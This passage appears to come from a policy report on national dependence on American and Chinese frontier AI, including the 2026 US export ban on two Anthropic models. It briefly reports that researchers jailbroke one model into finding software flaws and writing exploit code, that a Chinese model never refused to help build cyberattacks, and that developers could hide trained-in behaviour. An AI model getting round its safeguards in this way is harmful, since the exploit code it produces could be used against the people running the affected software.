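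Companies don't have to take part in any of this. The order says it creates no power to license models or approve their release. It is also weaker than an earlier draft, which asked for 90 days of access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

Outsiders can't easily tell how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. The government finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. The government still hadn't published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

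Companies are under pressure to join. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the White House publicly urged Meta in June to submit its models, when OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting theirs. Mondaq's legal commentary *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* suggests that taking part may be close to mandatory, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The labs saw in March what such scrutiny could involve, and saw it again in June with the brief export ban on Anthropic's best models.

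The administration has been much less forceful about general safety rules. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. It has no legal force, but Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

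### Does Washington command the labs or need them?

If the US government can direct the labs when it matters, their spending adds to American power almost as if the government had spent the money itself. If it can't, the United States has a milder form of the problem Britain and Europe have, which is dependence on companies they don't control.

The designation is good evidence that Washington can do a lab serious harm. The Pentagon's $200 million contract hardly mattered to Anthropic, which took in nearly that much on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. The danger was losing other customers, because many large American companies do some work for the military and could not risk losing it. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's measures, and the company estimated that the measures together would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion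 dollars. No private customer or foreign government could frighten so many of Anthropic's clients at once.

But Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and its sales continued to grow while it was excluded from Pentagon work. This doesn't prove that it could have survived the full punishment, because Lin suspended the harshest parts on 26 March, a month after Trump announced them. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Even if he had, the act might not have given him what he wanted, because it is much harder for a court to order several hundred researchers to build a better model next year than to order a company to hand over a file of model weights.

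The appeals court majority thought Anthropic was a risk because the Pentagon would always need the next version of Claude, and only Anthropic could train it. The Pentagon would depend on any replacement lab in the same way. According to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), the Justice Department's lawyers described AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't inspect them the way it inspects hardware, a description that also applies to every lab's models.

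The evidence best supports a mixture of the two readings, in which Washington can punish any one lab but still needs some of them. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time of the break. Washington can replace one lab with another only while several have models of similar quality. When Anthropic produced a model with unusual hacking abilities, government agencies were using it within two months of Trump's ban. Washington's position would weaken if one lab moved far ahead of the others, or if several refused the same uses. The second is plausible, since the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity.

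The United States still does well on the four questions applied to Varnia. No foreign government can switch off its models. An American supplier can refuse some uses, but the government can penalize it for refusing. The government can also write the rules, although it currently leaves most of them to the companies. If it loses one supplier, it has several others at home. It depends on its labs, but they also have to consider what it will do when they make plans.

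### Why London and Brussels lack the same hold

Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the dispute "could not take this shape" in Europe. European governments can reject a supplier. Britain's Procurement Act 2023, for example, lets ministers exclude companies from public contracts on national security grounds. But if Britain excluded Anthropic and wanted another frontier model, it would probably turn to OpenAI or Google, which are subject to the same American laws.

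Washington's advantage comes mainly from the labs being based in the United States. American courts can enforce orders against them, and American export law can restrict which foreigners use their technology.

The European Union can also impose large costs. Under its AI Act, it can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For Anthropic, that would be about $2 billion at its current rate of sales, which is in the same range as the losses it feared from the Pentagon's measures. However, a lab that found European rules intolerable could stop selling there, and the EU could not make it stay. Leaving American jurisdiction would be far harder, because the lab would have to move its staff and find new data centres, and it might need the US government's permission to take its models with it.

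Under the appeals court's broad definition, every American lab is a supply-chain risk to any foreign government that uses its models. The lab can train the next version to refuse certain tasks, and the US government can order the lab to withhold that version. The Pentagon decided it couldn't accept the first risk from an American company, while the UK and the EU face both.

They would also have fewer legal remedies. Section 3252 leaves out the hearings that American contractors normally receive before the government excludes them. The California court suggests that Congress omitted them because most of the hostile actors it had in mind were foreign and had no constitutional right to due process. Anthropic could use that right and its right to free speech to get the harshest measures suspended within a month. A European ministry that lost access to Claude could not bring the same case.

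## The 2026 ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most capable models, and the company switched both off worldwide for nearly three weeks. The order applied to Britain, Canada and the EU just as it applied to China. It is the clearest example so far of the risk a country takes by depending on American AI.

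### Who had access before the ban

Anthropic had already been restricting access to its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, for two months. On 7 April it limited the model to a small group of organisations because of its hacking abilities. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Willison (2026) agreed that the software industry needed time to prepare.

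The programme, Project Glasswing, lets members run the model on their own code, check the flaws it reports and repair the real ones before attackers have a tool as good. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners, all based in the United States, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations got access. Countries outside the programme still benefited somewhat, since a repair to Windows or Linux protects computers everywhere. But a Belgian water company, for example, could not use Mythos to check software it had written for itself.

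British banks were among the first in line for Mythos, under a plan that Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported on 16 April. Canada, Japan, France, Germany and the EU's own agencies had to wait longer, and Washington may have been part of the reason. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) says the White House opposed a plan in late April to widen access to 120 companies, reportedly arguing that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them all. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes the company's reply that "compute is not a constraint".

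On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) does not list the countries, but The Free Press Journal names India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, adds that NATO and Samsung joined. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to become the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

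Anthropic expected many rivals to have similar models six to twelve months after that June announcement. The newcomers had waited two months, so their head start would be between a seventh and a quarter shorter than the first members'.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5, released to the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to trusted Glasswing members. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

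Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, Anthropic now needed a licence to supply either model to any other country or to any "'foreign person' wherever located", and faced criminal and civil penalties for doing so without one. Under US export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore covered a French engineer in Ohio on a work visa as well as a hospital in Leeds.

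Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, describes a ban on access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign employees. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff in Britain and Canada could have lost access to its models.

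Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, including Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An IP address shows roughly where a user is, but not the user's nationality. Many requests also don't come directly from a person. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that companies build models into sales software, coding tools and automated agents, which send requests for whoever is using them. One American bank's account might carry requests from thousands of employees and contractors in a dozen countries.

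Anthropic's other models kept working, including Claude Opus 4.8, its best public model until that week. The order did not affect OpenAI's or Google's models.

### The jailbreak and the rival explanations

Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter. It later emerged that they concerned a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its compute, so the warning did not come from an obvious opponent of the company.

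The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version through David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It later ran the same tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones, including China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

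Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government's case also has a weakness. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks. When a congresswoman asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department (S&P Global, 2026). According to Anthropic, researchers from that same centre tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

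Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), couldn't tell whether the motive was a grudge or extreme caution. He found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep the best models from Britain. Others blamed Anthropic, which had spent months publicly warning about the dangers of Mythos.

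The order was a poor fit for the stated worry. A jailbreak works as well for a criminal in the United States as for one abroad, so a ban on foreigners alone would have left much of the danger in place. Commerce probably based the rule on nationality because export law, which applies only to foreigners, was the quickest power it had.

### How an export control reaches a model on a server

Export controls restrict the supply of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. In AI, the US government had applied them mainly to chips. The Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter requires no public consultation. Kessler said it also doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence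 applications.

Shipping a chip to Shanghai is clearly an export, but it is much less clear that anything is exported when someone in Paris asks Claude a question, because the model stays on Anthropic's servers and only the answer is sent abroad. American law also covers "deemed exports", so an engineer who shows controlled blueprints to a Chinese colleague in California counts as exporting them to China. The Commerce Department applied this idea to people using a model.

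Rozenshtein separates three things that such a control might cover:

- *The weights.* These are the technology itself, so the legal case is strongest here. But ordinary users never receive them, and a control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign staff.
- *The answers.* The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, and a complete ban only if the model's filters don't work.
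- *Any use of the model.* Lutnick's letter went this far, and the legal case is weakest here.

Another law firm's analysis, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), explains why. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the department's export bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using such grounds to require a licence for every foreigner.

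The government's best argument is that a foreign lab can get some of the technology without the weights through distillation, which means asking a model an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs, even though skilled engineers can sometimes work backwards from them to the source code, and that it would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly.

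These doubts did not help users abroad, because Anthropic obeyed the order within hours and no ally could have won a court ruling in that time. An American customer sued on 23 June, but the Commerce Department lifted the order a week later.

### How the order ended, and the limits on GPT-5.6

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and that week Dario Amodei met Trump at the G7 summit in France. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) puts the number at more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations, but the new letter also covered their foreign employees, so a French engineer at an American company on the list could use Mythos 5 again before a French company could. Lutnick kept the right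 to change the list "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to future models, staff to help test them and a significant amount of compute. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

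| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected Glasswing members |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | US organisations on Lutnick's list |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Legally open again, but ENISA was still waiting |

Not everyone abroad regained access to Mythos as soon as the legal ban ended. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other American and foreign partners. The next day the European Commission confirmed that ENISA's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). This implies that ENISA had never had the model. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026)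 lists ENISA among the bodies that lost access on 12 June, but the Commission's account is better evidence.

OpenAI faced a milder restriction. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked it to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Mayer Brown describes what is almost certainly the same launch without naming the company. On 26 June, the developer released its models to a "small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with the government. It called the limit a "short-term step" and expected a wider release within weeks. Americans outside the group also had to wait. For a company in Munich, though, it makes little practical difference whether a lab limits access because of an order or a request.

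### What users abroad lost

The claim that attracted the most attention in Britain came from Al Carns, a Labour MP and former armed forces minister, who wrote that British companies had been testing Fable 5 and that hospitals had been "piloting" it. His post, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, named no hospital. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* goes further and claims that hospitals and financial firms had built Fable 5 into their work, but it gives no source. The public had had Fable 5 for three days, so very few hospitals can have come to rely on it. Moving a pilot project back to Opus 4.8 would be inconvenient but would hardly endanger patients.

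The most specific complaint came from an American company, Legion. The San Jose start-up makes drafting software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion claimed in its lawsuit that every day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive, as TechSpot's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports. That claim is hard to take at full value, because it comes from a plaintiff and concerns a tool that wasn't publicly available two weeks before.

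Security teams may have lost more, since Mythos 5's greatest strength was finding flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, from firms including Nvidia and Adobe, said in an open letter that the ban hampered efforts to find and repair them. But they also described Anthropic's models as only an incremental advance over rivals such as Kimi. If that is true, the ban can't have set defenders back far. The harm is also hard to measure, because a flaw missed in June might cause trouble a year later or never.

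European executives were more worried about a future cut-off than about this one. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said that "almost nobody took seriously" the idea of an American cut-off before that weekend (Birchall, 2026, *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*). None of the executives in the article described a specific loss.

### How Brussels, London and Ottawa responded

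The political reaction was far larger than the documented harm. The European Commission first responded on 14 June, when its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, accepted that the new models raised serious security concerns but said that measures against them "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission then held talks with the White House, since Anthropic could not restore access without Washington's permission.

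The British government spent the first weekend lobbying for an exemption but did not get one. A single anonymous source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called AI capability the central question for national defence. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, said that security now depended more on "code than cannons" and criticised Britain for putting safety rules ahead of building its own AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

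Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was calmer, although his government had gained access to Mythos only that month (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*). He said nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be at fault if it failed to "build out and diversify". At the G7 he compared reliance on a single AI provider to the hidden risks behind the 2008 financial crisis.

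Most of this was talk, at least in June. France was one exception. It cited the ban when it announced that it would replace software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company, with a French product. The European Commission had published the EU's large package of proposals on technological sovereignty nine days before the ban, so the package was not a response to it.

There is little sign that allied pressure ended the ban. Lutnick first exempted American organisations and then lifted the rule worldwide, without singling out any ally. Anthropic made the visible concessions between those two decisions. The allies may still have helped, mainly by providing the venue for the G7 summit, where Amodei's meeting with Trump seemed to soften the president's view of the company.

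### A mild test of dependence

The ban leaves little doubt that the US government can cut off its closest allies' access to Anthropic's models overnight, without consulting them or giving them a reason. Anthropic's revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year, which gave the company a strong reason to want the ban lifted, but it still complied the same evening.

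The ban is much weaker evidence of whether a country could manage without American models. It was short, the banned models were new, and users could go back to the ones they had used the week before. Most of those, such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were also American. If the US government had blocked them too, a British company would have had to choose between Chinese open-weight models and weaker European ones, and find somewhere to run them.

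Foreign users were lucky that the ban also hit Americans. American customers lost Fable 5 on the same evening, and they could sue in Washington and lobby officials who had to listen to them. If Anthropic had been able to identify its users' nationalities, most of those customers would have kept the model and had far less reason to complain. The labs could build nationality checks. Banks already check identity documents when they open accounts, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig is advising companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals. Better checks would make the next ban more precise, and therefore easier to impose and maintain.

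The government has kept that option open. In his July testimony, Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier releases and pointed to the June executive order on pre-release review as the current framework. When a congressman asked what would make the next lab cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The details of that framework were still secret in September, so a bank in Toronto or a ministry in Berlin could not check in any public text whether it could get a model early as a "trusted partner".

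## China: competing with less compute, and giving models away

The June ban changed little in China, because OpenAI and Anthropic already refused to serve customers there. Washington had also been restricting China's supply of AI chips since October 2022. Chinese labs still make the best models outside the United States, and many of these are open-weight, so a British or Canadian company that permanently lost access to Claude and GPT would probably switch to a Chinese model.

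### American chip controls and their reversals

The 2022 rules barred exports to China of Nvidia's best AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. Nvidia then designed weaker chips that fell just under the limits. Washington tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia made an even weaker chip, the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration in effect banned the H20 too, and Nvidia sold none in China the following quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

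That summer the administration changed course and let H20 sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 for 25%. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese firms from buying American chips, to protect its own chipmakers.

Nvidia and other supporters of chip sales to China argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, opposes looser export rules because it thinks Huawei can't catch up without them. Later evidence favours the Council. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't make enough for China. Huawei would therefore lose little if a competitor took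 some of its orders.

Chinese labs have also rented chips in foreign data centres, which American rules long allowed. In November 2026, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that new US rules were restricting these rentals and had helped delay GLM-5.5, the next model from the Beijing lab Z.ai. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to need twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If compute sets the pace of its releases, at least half of Moonshot's supply is abroad.

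### Huawei's chips and the Horinger data centre

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful on average. In H100-equivalents, the totals are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power.

Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. It has relied on foreign parts. Engineers who took apart its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled some of these parts and smuggled others, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's domestic supply of this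 memory in 2028 would raise that to only about 11%.

Huawei's flagship data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much compute this leaves for a single site. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied the campus using satellite images. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the researchers counted and measured the cooling units on each building to calculate how much power the machines inside could draw. They excluded one zone with too few cooling towers for AI and found four finished buildings elsewhere that could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They concluded that three of the four were running, partly because the images showed water vapour above one cooling tower and coloured smears where fans had moved during the exposure.

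Satellite images don't show which chips are inside the buildings. Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's sales about four months before each building opened, estimating 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Since a 910C has about 76% of the computing power of an H100, the campus has roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Even 141,000 H100-equivalents, which is also the size that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects for the campus in early 2028, would be only an eighth of Colossus 2.

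Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a planned cluster that would use Huawei's new Ascend 950DT. Each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so the cluster would roughly match Horinger. The cluster would need half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

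Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by wiring more of them together. One of its systems links 384 chips so closely that they work almost as a single machine, while Nvidia's equivalent links 72. This uses a lot of electricity. Horinger gets about 475 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, compared with nearly 900 at OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025.

Software is another weakness. Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them. Still, Meituan, a food-delivery company, said it had trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (another word for weights) entirely on Chinese processors, according to Fortune (2026). But when Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, checked its 4,000 most downloaded models in May, Z.ai was the only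 notable lab it found that disclosed using Huawei's chips.

### Efficiency and distillation

A lab with few chips has to get more out of each one. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion of them to process each word. This design, called a mixture of experts, cut the arithmetic per word to about a twentieth of what the full network would have needed. DeepSeek trained the model on about 2,000 of the weakened chips that Nvidia had designed for China.

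The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests that American restrictions may have sped up the search for such savings. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean China can close the gap, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and American labs can apply them to far more chips.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is another way to save compute. The stronger model's developer has already done the trial and error needed to produce good answers, so the imitator only has to collect and learn from them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fake accounts. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents and found that distillation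 methods are becoming more sophisticated.

Nobody outside China's labs knows how much of their performance comes from distillation. The delays of November 2026 might have shown how much, because OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their defences against it. But Washington restricted the Chinese labs' foreign compute at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which of the two slowed them.

### Who pays for Chinese AI

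Private money pays for most Chinese models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose profits paid for its early research. Alibaba funds its Qwen models with money from its online shopping and cloud computing businesses. In 2025 it promised to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, about what Amazon plans to spend in three months of 2026. Z.ai raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. It had sales of $105 million in 2025, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) records that investors valued it at $65 billion by July.

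The state invests further down the supply chain, in chip factories, electricity and land. The third round of its national semiconductor fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that local governments, including Inner Mongolia's, were cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. At Horinger, land clearing began after an official ceremony in October 2023, and satellite images show that builders demolished whole villages. The first building was running 20 months later.

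Huawei belongs to its employees rather than the state, but it designs the chips that the state most wants Chinese labs to use. In June, the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's largest model on a thousand of Huawei's Ascend chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*).

The Chinese government also tries to create customers through a programme called AI+, which pushes AI into factories, hospitals, transport and public offices, according to the Bank of Finland's China researchers (BOFIT, 2026). The labs need the help because, according to LeadLeo Research Institute's *Where China's AI models really make money*, Chinese customers are less used to paying for subscriptions, so vendors earn much of their money from cloud services and one-off projects.

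American labs rely almost entirely on customers and investors, while the Chinese state makes chips and power cheaper for the whole industry and lets the labs compete. This has produced dozens of strong Chinese labs against three American leaders, by the count in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). Having so many labs leaves each with fewer of the scarce chips, but China doesn't depend on any one of them, whereas the Pentagon came close to depending on Anthropic. Unlike Anthropic, a Chinese lab that defied the army couldn't count on the courts.

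### How many months behind

Analysts usually measure the gap by how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese one is now. They therefore need a single scale for models that took different tests. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, uses item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit thousands of right and wrong answers.

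On that scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 in April 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high. V4 was about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

Other estimates of the gap differ. Epoch AI uses its own index of general ability, while UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. DeepSeek published its own estimate for V4, which the Council on Foreign Relations quotes. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thinks Kimi K3 almost closed the gap in July, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

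| Chinese models | Ability measured | Who made the estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models since 2023 | General | Epoch AI | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | CAISI | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | DeepSeek | 3 to 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | CAISI | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | UK AISI | 4 to 7 months |
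| Kimi K3, July 2026 | General | Fedasiuk | A few weeks |

The choice of tests explains part of the spread. V4 did much better on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report than on CAISI's, some of which are private, so no developer could have trained on them.

The estimated lag also depends on which American models are counted. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but not Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released 37 days earlier. This comparison gives a lag of weeks. But Anthropic had given selected partners Mythos Preview in April, and that model was far ahead of Kimi K3, at least at hacking. Counting it would increase the lag on hacking to more than three months.

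Months are also a poor measure of distance when progress comes in jumps. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models of 2026 have trailed closed ones by four months on average, and by eight points on its index. It also finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so eight points is about seven months of normal progress. The four-month and eight-point gaps can both be right, because when an American lab releases a much better model, the gap in points grows that day, but the gap in months grows only as weeks pass without a Chinese model that matches it.

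Most of these tests show a gap of roughly four to eight months, but the newest results are closer. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came fourth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the best American model, and a DeepSeek model came second on Artificial Analysis's hacking test (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). Those models came out before the November restrictions had much time to take effect.

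### Are downloadable models enough?

If a hospital in Leeds can download and keep a model that is half a year behind the best, Britain may not need a frontier lab. Dozens of Chinese labs compete to produce the next one, so users don't depend on a single supplier, and prices are low. In UK AISI's tests, running one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek didn't get as far.

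American companies offer the best evidence for this view, because they can buy any American model, yet many choose Chinese ones. The Republican chairs of two House of Representatives committees published a report on the trend on 20 November 2026. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs accept that the models are cheap, easy to customise and good, but consider them a security risk that would take years to remove. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure while the US builds up its own open models. If Congress agrees, a European supplier to an American defence contractor might have to drop its Chinese models too.

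The chairs' worry about security has some basis. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop a working cyberattack, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. By CAISI's measure, an earlier Moonshot model was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. A bank can keep its data from reaching China by running a downloaded model on its own machines, but it can't rule out that the developer trained in hidden behaviour, since nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to check. Nobody can rule that out for Claude either, but a British bank has more reason to trust a company in San Francisco than one that Chinese law requires to help the intelligence services.

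The lag could also grow, because Chinese labs face the memory shortage, the new limits on foreign compute and the defences against distillation all at once. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that American labs increasingly use AI to develop the next model, which could speed up the leaders most. And if Chinese open-weight models depend heavily on distilling American ones, American labs can make them worse by protecting their own models better.

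Chinese labs could stop giving models away altogether. They do it partly because they are short of compute and customers. When others run a model on their own chips, the lab gains users and a reputation without paying to serve those users. A lab with enough chips, or with a model people would pay a lot for, would have less reason to give its models away.

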